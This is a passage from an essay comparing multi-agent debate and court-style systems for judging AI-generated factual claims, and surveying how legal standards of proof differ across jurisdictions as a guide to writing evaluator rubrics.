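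Debate did produce better explanations. Thirty-six people with postgraduate expertise in communications or journalism compared explanations for 50 claims that both trained systems had judged correctly. Depending on the criterion, they preferred the debate's explanation in 50.5 to 57.6 percent of comparisons and the single evaluator's in 14.9 to 16.7 percent. A debate can also bring up a passage that an evaluator overlooked. In one case about a New Zealand law, single evaluators concluded that a legal duty did not exist because parliament had rejected amendments to add it, but the debater arguing against the claim pointed out that the law already contained the duty.

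### Three copies of one model

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The three read the same evidence and debated for two rounds, then a fixed rule combined their verdicts.

The panel's accuracy on six datasets ranged from 8.5 points above a single evaluator's to 4.4 points below. The panel was reliably better on two datasets and reliably worse on one, and the results on the other three were inconclusive. But the single evaluator was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the results do not isolate the effect of debate. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, the panel did slightly worse on the dataset where it had shown its largest gain.

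Other measurements may explain why this kind of debate adds little. The panel's second-round arguments were mostly close to those from the first. The advocate and the domain expert also tended to be wrong about the same claims, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 depending on the dataset. The skeptic's errors were more independent on some datasets, but the other two could outvote it.

The order of speaking also affected the panel's accuracy, which ranged from 73.2 to 81.2 percent on a dataset of scientific claims. The first speaker tended to pull the others toward the verdict its role favored. An evaluator who wants several independent readings should therefore collect them before any model sees another's answer.

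### A full courtroom with more evidence

PROClaim, from *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026), copies far more of a trial. It has a Plaintiff Counsel, a Defense Counsel, expert witnesses and a presiding Court. Both counsel can search for new evidence during the debate, and later swap sides and argue the case again. Three models from different families then vote on the verdict.

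The system also has a rule for admitting evidence. A model rates each item's relevance and credibility from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies the two ratings. It admits items that score above 0.5, marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed, and discards the rest. This only partly resembles legal practice, because courts usually treat an ordinary witness's credibility as a question of weight, not admissibility.

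PROClaim judged 81.7 percent of 120 claims about COVID-19 correctly, compared with 71.7 percent for a simpler debate, but it used about 211,000 tokens per claim, compared with about 19,000. A single call to GPT-5 mini, the model that played Plaintiff Counsel, was right 85.8 percent of the time with less than a third as much evidence. The single call got only five more claims right than PROClaim, whose accuracy varied from 79.0 to 95.0 percent over three runs. The results therefore do not prove that the single call is better, but they give no reason to use the court-like procedure instead.

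When PROClaim's panel finds a claim inconclusive, the system counts it as supported, a rule Chowdhury and colleagues compare with the presumption of innocence. This makes the system's accuracy harder to interpret. All 120 test claims were either supported or refuted, so every inconclusive finding on a supported claim was scored as correct.

The search for new evidence seems to be the most useful part of the system. Without it, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, although that version also had a lower limit on the number of rounds. The three voting models agreed more often in that version, despite being wrong more often. Using one voting model instead of three lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, and removing the second debate with swapped sides lowered it by 4.2. A single evaluator could also search several times before answering, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not test one.

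### Independent readers without advocates

GauntletScore, the commercial fact-checker that Hobbs and Hinson describe, combines independent readings without debate. It divides a claim into parts and asks models from different companies about them. Two models read every claim, and a third also reads it unless both find the claim supported with high confidence. A contradiction counts only if two of the models agree on it, and pieces of evidence from the same origin count as one.

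On 29,320 claims, the system had a balanced accuracy of 79.51 percent, which is the average of its accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. Two of its models scored 1.66 and 2.17 points lower when used alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, however, the third model scored 79.63 alone and the full system 80.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system's advantage over the first two models may therefore come largely from the third, which it consulted on about four claims in five. The number of readings was not equal here either, because each model used alone gave only one.

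Compared with the third model alone, the combined system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Requiring two models to agree on a contradiction makes it harder to reject a claim, much as lowering the threshold for accepting one would.

### What real advocates add

A defender of court-like procedures could reply that none of these results is a fair test of adversarial argument. Opposing parties in a real dispute have a stake in the outcome, which models lack, and often have different information. If two copies of one model are given the same documents, neither can provide any information that the evaluator would miss in a single careful reading.

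This is a good reply, but it is a better defense of trials than of the systems that imitate them. Assigning a side to a model is easy, and lawyers also argue for whichever side hires them. But a client gives a lawyer information and a reason to find more. The results from PROClaim fit this explanation, since removing the search for new evidence hurt its performance more than any other change.

Some systems do give their debaters different information. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. They answer separately at first, then read each other's responses. If they still disagree, a third model decides. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judging model could not see, and a tool checked their quotations from it. According to the paper's title, debating with more persuasive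 models led to more truthful answers. Debate has an obvious purpose there, because the judging model depends on the debaters for evidence.

In a dispute over the bridge, an insurer that would have to pay for storm damage would have a reason to look for the maintenance schedule, and the town would have a reason to look for an inspection report showing that the bearing was sound on Monday afternoon. Two copies of a model that had read only the weather log, the closure notice and the engineer's note would not find either document, however long they debated. An evaluator with a limited budget would probably do better to search for those documents than to run a debate.

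## What changes from one legal system to another

Many court-like evaluation systems imitate an American or English trial. In much of continental Europe, judges do more of the work of gathering and questioning the evidence. Standards of proof also differ between countries, so an instruction to apply "the civil standard" means different things in England and Germany. Linna and Linna point out that some rules about the burden of proof are unwritten, so an evaluator can't always look up the local rule.

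### Middle standards and serious allegations

American law has three main standards of proof. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court had to decide which one a state must meet to confine a person to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him, and he argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court required at least clear and convincing evidence, the middle standard.

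The Court reasoned partly from the harm that mistakes cause. Under the preponderance standard the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally, and the Court thought that someone who might lose his liberty should bear less of that risk than the state. But failing to treat a person who is ill also does harm. The Court added that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove illness and dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. The formula that sets thresholds by comparing the harm of two mistakes doesn't account for this last reason, because it ignores how much evidence anyone can obtain.

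English law has only two main standards of proof. Judges usually tell criminal juries to convict only if they are sure of guilt. In civil cases, a party must prove a fact on the balance of probabilities, which is equivalent to the American preponderance standard. In *R (N) v Mental Health Review Tribunal* (2005), the Court of Appeal applied the civil standard to the continued detention of patients in mental hospitals. The United States, which shares England's legal tradition, requires stronger proof for much the same decision.

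Common-law countries also disagree about serious allegations. In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords confirmed that neither the seriousness of an allegation nor its consequences change the civil standard in England, but English judges do consider how unlikely the alleged event is. Lord Hoffmann's example in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001) was that it takes stronger evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. Australia's Evidence Act 1995, by contrast, requires civil courts to take the gravity of an allegation into account when they decide whether the proof is sufficient.

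A rubric that tells evaluators to "take more care with serious claims" conflates these ideas. Suppose a model writes that a named engineer falsified an inspection report. The evaluator should start from a low probability if such fraud is rare, and should set a high threshold for accepting the claim if a false accusation would do great harm. These are separate adjustments, and a rubric should specify which of them to make.

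"Clear and convincing" is an especially risky phrase to borrow. In *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada held that civil cases have only one standard, the balance of probabilities, and that evidence must always be "clear, convincing and cogent" enough to meet it. A Canadian lawyer could reasonably take the phrase to mean evidence that makes a claim more likely than not, and accept the bridge claim at a probability of 0.57, while an American lawyer would read it as a higher standard and reject the claim.

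### Personal conviction in France and Germany

French and German law describe proof in terms of the judge's state of mind. Under Article 353 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure, the judges and jurors who try the most serious crimes must ask themselves only whether they have an *intime conviction*, or deep personal conviction. French law has no general rule that a civil claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. Under Section 286 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, the court decides by its free conviction whether a factual allegation is true.

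Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained that test in 1970, when it ruled against Anna Anderson, who said she was Anastasia, a daughter of the last Russian tsar. The court held that a judge needs a degree of certainty that is usable in practical life and silences doubt without excluding it completely. The formula applies to civil cases, although it sounds closer to the English criminal standard than to the balance of probabilities. German courts use a more-likely-than-not test for some limited purposes, such as interim orders.

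In *A Comparative View of Standards of Proof* (2002), Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin argued that continental courts require stronger proof in civil cases than common-law courts do, and that this difference is hard to justify. If a mistaken judgment is equally bad for either side, any threshold above 0.5 causes more mistakes than necessary and favors defendants. They suggested that continental courts keep the high standard because a judgment seems more legitimate when the judge appears certain, whereas common-law courts openly accept some doubt.

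Michele Taruffo replied in *Rethinking the Standards of Proof* (2003) that Clermont and Sherwin had treated several different systems as one. He also disputed their reading of *intime conviction* (personal conviction). Older European law fixed the value of each kind of evidence in advance, and *intime conviction* freed judges from those rules. On his reading, it governs how judges may reason, not how much proof they need.

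Christoph Engel's *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction* (2009) gives a psychological reason to expect similar verdicts under the two standards. People who weigh conflicting evidence tend to reinterpret it to fit the conclusion they are moving toward. A judge who starts with a slight preference for one side may therefore end up convinced, and would then find for that side under either standard.

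Presumptions can narrow the gap too. When events follow a typical pattern, German courts accept prima facie proof (*Anscheinsbeweis*). If one car rear-ends another, the court normally infers that the rear driver was at fault, unless that driver shows a serious possibility that something unusual happened. Italy's highest court went further in 2008 and adopted a more-likely-than-not test for causation in civil liability, so not every continental country fits Clermont and Sherwin's description.

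Doctrine alone cannot settle whether practice differs. A direct test would give judges in several countries the same case files and compare their verdicts.

An evaluator who reads only the doctrine will still get different answers from different legal systems. At a probability of 0.8, the bridge claim passes the American and English civil standards. It probably fails under the German formula, because the three documents do nothing to silence the doubt about wear. A rubric also can't rely on asking a language model whether it is convinced, because the answer would be a statement of confidence, and such statements are often poorly calibrated.

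### Whether inference needs its own test

In *Hodge's Case* (1838), an English judge told jurors they could convict on circumstantial evidence only if it ruled out every rational conclusion except the prisoner's guilt. Courts in several countries have since rejected, kept or reworked that instruction.

The United States Supreme Court, in *Holland v. United States* (1954), rejected the rule that jurors must be told circumstantial evidence has to exclude every reasonable hypothesis except guilt. A married couple's net worth had grown by about $113,000 over three years in which they reported about $31,000 in taxable income, and they said the difference was cash saved in earlier years. The Court held that jurors who understand reasonable doubt need no further test for circumstantial evidence, and it called the extra instruction confusing and incorrect. The House of Lords took the same view in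 *McGreevy v DPP* (1973), an appeal from Northern Ireland, and courts in England and Wales also follow that decision.

These rulings fit the rule that direct and circumstantial evidence have equal standing. They do not make weak inferences acceptable, because a juror who sees a reasonable innocent explanation still has a reasonable doubt.

*Holland* also required the government to investigate the taxpayers' explanations if they were reasonable and could be checked, but it did not require the government to disprove every conceivable source of the money. An evaluator could likewise check a specific rival explanation, such as planned work on a particular date, without ruling out every other reason a bridge might close.

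India's Supreme Court kept a demanding test for convicting on circumstantial evidence in *Sharad Birdhichand Sarda v. State of Maharashtra* (1984). A young woman had died of cyanide poisoning a few months after her wedding, and the lower courts had sentenced her husband to death for murder. The Supreme Court acquitted him because her letters left suicide as a reasonable possibility. It set five conditions. The prosecution must fully establish the circumstances, and they must be consistent only with guilt and conclusive in nature. They must also exclude every possible hypothesis except guilt and form a chain so complete that it leaves no reasonable ground for believing the accused innocent.

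The fourth condition refers to every "possible" hypothesis and the fifth to "reasonable" grounds. An experienced judge can read the two together, but a language model that applies its instructions literally might reject every inferred claim, since some other explanation is always possible. A rubric should use only one of these words and give examples of what it covers.

In *R. v. Villaroman* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an innocent explanation does not have to rest on proven facts. It can also arise from a gap in the evidence, provided that logic and experience make it reasonable and not merely speculative. A repair technician had found child pornography on a man's laptop, and the question was whether the owner knowingly possessed it. Although it stated this rule, the Supreme Court set aside the Alberta Court of Appeal's acquittal of the owner.

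The choice of rule affects the bridge claim even before anyone finds the maintenance schedule. Under the compromise modeled on self-defense, the model could ignore planned work until the challenger produced some evidence of it. Under the Canadian rule in *Villaroman*, an evaluator could immediately ask why the closure notice gives no reason, and treat planned work as a reasonable possibility because towns often close bridges for it. The evaluator's task is easier to limit under the compromise, but the Canadian rule offers more protection when the documents are incomplete.

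Australia's High Court held in *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990) that a jury does not have to find every item of circumstantial evidence proved beyond reasonable doubt. But if a fact is an indispensable link in the reasoning toward guilt, the jury must be satisfied of it to that standard. Facts that add support like strands in a cable can each be less certain. The state of Victoria has since abolished the requirement for indispensable links in its Jury Directions Act 2015, so the rule varies even within Australia.

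An evaluator who followed *Shepherd* would treat "the storm damaged the bridge" and "the damage caused the closure" as indispensable links. Checking them separately is a good way to find the weak one, but it isn't enough, because each link can pass a threshold while the probability that both are true falls below it.

In Italy, a criminal court may infer a fact from indications only if they are serious, precise and consistent with one another (Article 192 of the Code of Criminal Procedure). Article 2729 of the Civil Code sets a similar rule for civil cases. Italian courts generally treat an indication as precise if it is not equally open to another interpretation. The engineer's note would probably fail this test, because a crack with no recorded date or cause could be the result of wear as easily as storm damage. Once the schedule turns up, the documents are also no longer consistent with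 one another. A rubric could use these checks to make annotators identify the ambiguous document, but it would still need a rule for how much ambiguity to tolerate.

### Scotland's third verdict and its second source

Until recently, Scottish criminal courts could return three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. "Not proven" and "not guilty" don't correspond to the labels "not enough information" and "refuted", despite the resemblance. Scottish Business News' *Scotland's not proven verdict scrapped in landmark justice reform* explains that not proven had the same legal effect as not guilty, and that critics said it confused juries. A verdict of not guilty doesn't establish innocence, so it also covers cases in which the evidence merely fell short.

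The Scottish Parliament voted by 71 to 46 to abolish the not proven verdict. Its *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* received Royal Assent on 30 October 2025, and the change applies to all new criminal trials from 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) reports that all three verdicts remain available in jury trials if the court had read out the indictment before that date, and in trials without a jury if the first witness had already been sworn in.

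Scotland's abolition of the "not proven" verdict is not a reason for evaluators to merge "refuted" with "not enough information", because these labels differ in meaning and the two Scottish acquittals did not. A third label needs its own definition and consequence. It may also change how people use the other labels. Rachel Ormston and colleagues (2019) ran 64 mock juries for the Scottish Government and found that removing "not proven" might lead more jurors to favor conviction in finely balanced cases.

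The same reform raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of 15 jurors to ten. Jurors still apply the test of reasonable doubt, but convictions are now harder to obtain. The voting rule also affects what a panel of evaluators accepts. If 15 evaluators vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of accepting a claim, a simple majority accepts it about 79 percent of the time and a two-thirds majority about 40 percent. A rubric for a panel must therefore specify the voting rule as well as the standard that each member applies.

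Scottish criminal law also requires corroboration. Evidence from at least two independent sources must support the essential facts that a crime occurred and that the accused committed it. A jury that fully believes a single witness still cannot convict on that testimony alone. Scotland abolished this requirement for civil cases in 1988.

Requiring corroboration protects against an error in one source, which a high probability threshold may not do if the evaluator wrongly trusts that source. It also excludes many sound claims, such as a date that appears only in an official notice. A rubric with this requirement has to specify which fact needs a second source. For example, the maintenance schedule corroborates the claim that the bridge closed on Tuesday but makes it less likely that storm damage was the reason.

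### Different standards at different stages

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offenses, raises its standard as a case proceeds. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, sets four tests:

| Decision | Test |
|---|---|
| Open an investigation | A reasonable basis to proceed |
| Issue an arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime |
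| Send the case to trial | Substantial grounds to believe it |
| Convict | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

The court's judges have disagreed about how to apply these tests to rival explanations. In 2009, a pre-trial chamber refused to include genocide in an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The Appeals Chamber reversed that decision in 2010, holding that prosecutors must rule out every other reasonable conclusion to secure a conviction, but not to obtain a warrant.

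An evaluator makes decisions in stages too. At 0.57, the bridge claim may justify another search for documents but not inclusion in a published report. A rubric could handle both decisions by setting one threshold for "worth checking" and a higher one for "safe to publish", as long as it gave the two thresholds different names.

In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) also distinguishes the reliability of a single item of evidence from the standard of proof for the final verdict. Now that AI can fabricate convincing video, a defendant can dismiss genuine footage as fake. That objection takes almost no effort to make, but answering it may require the original files, specialist software and expert testimony. Even so, judges at the International Criminal Court can't require a defendant to prove that a video is fake, because the Rome Statute forbids shifting the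 burden of proof to the accused.

Dashti proposes three steps. First, the party relying on the item gives basic evidence of its authenticity and origin. The objecting party must then identify a concrete reason for doubt, but need not prove the item false. If it does identify one, the judges decide how much further checking is proportionate. The court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so Dashti illustrates the proposal with hypothetical cases.

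The same steps would work for a challenge to the closure notice. Whoever relies on the notice would say where it came from. Suggesting that it could be a forgery would not be enough to reopen the question of whether it is genuine, but showing that the town had stopped using that letterhead would be. Even if the evaluator then disregarded the notice, that would not settle the claim about the storm.

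### How courts treat output from AI

Like evaluators, courts now have to judge AI output, because parties want to use it as evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, including when the expert relies on an AI system. The rule does not cover witnesses who are not experts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system might report its result without knowing how the system works.

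Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap, but it is not in force. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026 (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend action on the rule, revised the text and planned further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advocacy group LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary.

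Under the revised draft, the party offering AI output must establish four things:

- The output will help the judge or jury.
- It is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

That party would also have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the court could rely on other proof. Some commenters on the original draft thought unbiased validation tests should be enough without an expert.

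The fourth condition is the most useful for judging an evaluator, because a method that is reliable on one kind of document may fail on another.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. According to the abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but it has many exceptions, which courts could use to separate acceptable AI statements from unacceptable ones. The committee considers the present hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

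Ontario, Canada, is also writing rules on AI-generated evidence. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could ask a party to identify the AI system, its training data, its inputs and its prompts. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible, warns that the wording of a prompt can bias the output. Asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different result from asking about the worker's lack of productivity. The rules would not force parties to reveal their prompts, but a judge could exclude the output if they refused. The wording of an evaluator's prompt can also bias its verdicts, so anyone who publishes the verdicts should publish the prompt with them.

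Ontario and the United States would allocate the burden differently when one party suspects a fake. Under the American draft Rule 901(c), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has also considered, the challenger must first make a threshold showing that AI fabricated the item. The party offering it must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. Ontario would presume material inadmissible once a court found that it was undisclosed AI output. Unlike the American draft, which tests whether the item is authentic, the Ontario rule also penalizes concealment, and an evaluator concerned only with truth has little reason to copy that penalty.

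A single item of evidence can be subject to more than one standard, as a separate American proposal shows. The committee wants Rule 104 to state that a party must prove the facts needed for admissibility by a preponderance of the evidence. To show relevance, however, the party would only need to persuade the judge that a jury could reasonably find the item relevant. In the bridge example, an evaluator could consider the schedule if it might reasonably concern this bridge, but still require much more before relying on it to reject the claim. If a rubric gives one threshold without specifying which decision it governs, evaluators can't tell whether it applies to considering the schedule or to relying on it.

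### A rubric without legal names

Legal vocabulary is useful because it separates the strength of evidence from who must supply it, and both from whether to consider a document at all. It also comes with centuries of worked examples. But evaluators can keep these distinctions and examples without using the legal terms.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* comes close to this approach. It uses a 50 percent benchmark to judge tools that predict violent crime and mentions the preponderance standard only as an analogy, because the rules for detaining people before trial vary and often state no probability. The benchmark is a number, so a reader who has never studied American law can apply it.

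Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2019) studied how different countries treat evidence that traces cryptocurrency payments. They found that national rules of proof vary greatly, but drew from them seven requirements that should satisfy most courts, including authenticity, reliability and verifiability. These requirements may apply so widely because they cover how investigators should handle evidence, not how much evidence is enough to convict.

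A rubric for evaluators has to set that amount too. It could replace legal phrases with direct instructions:

| Legal phrase | What it leaves unclear | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Apply the civil standard" | Which country's | A wrong "supported" or "refuted" label is four times as bad as leaving a claim "unproven" |
| "The model has the burden of proof" | Which burden, and which label follows | If the evidence does not settle the claim, label it "unproven" |
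| "Exclude every reasonable hypothesis" | Whether a rival needs evidence | Consider every cause the documents mention, and any common cause they fail to rule out |
| "Require corroboration" | For which fact | Require two sources with separate origins for any accusation against a named person |

An evaluator that can abstain needs two thresholds, and the first instruction determines both. With these penalties, it should label a claim "supported" when its probability is above 0.75 and "refuted" when it is below 0.25. The bridge claim is supported at 0.8 and unproven at 0.57, whether the evaluator trained in Texas, Toronto or Berlin.

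The instruction about rivals is meant to have the evaluator consider them before choosing a number, which makes planned work harder to overlook. It does not raise the standard, because a claim with a probability above 0.75 is already more than three times as probable as all its rivals combined.

Even with direct instructions, two evaluators could put the bridge claim at 0.7 and 0.85 and so choose different labels. Words such as "common" still need interpretation, just as "reasonable" does. Courts like Nevada's, which refused to put a number on reasonable doubt, would also object that 0.75 suggests more precision than anyone has.

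Someone must also decide how serious each kind of error is. A court that uses an established standard relies on a choice that legislators or earlier judges made and defended in public, but a rubric's author may have chosen the figure of four by personal judgment alone. Stating the figure at least lets users see that judgment and change it, which they couldn't do if the rubric said only "clear and convincing".

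Legal names remain the better choice when the user has to meet a legal standard. A tool that helps American lawyers prepare for a civil trial should use the terms the judge will use, and state the jurisdiction, type of case and stage of the proceedings. The names must also stay when they are part of the claim. If a model writes that a court found fraud "by clear and convincing evidence", the evaluator must check whether the court applied that standard.

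For other uses, an experiment could compare legal names with direct instructions. Researchers could recruit annotators from several legal systems and give them and a set of models the same partly supported claims. Half of the annotators and half of the models would get the legal names, and the rest would get direct instructions. If direct instructions did not improve agreement between annotators from different countries, the main argument for dropping the names would be much weaker.
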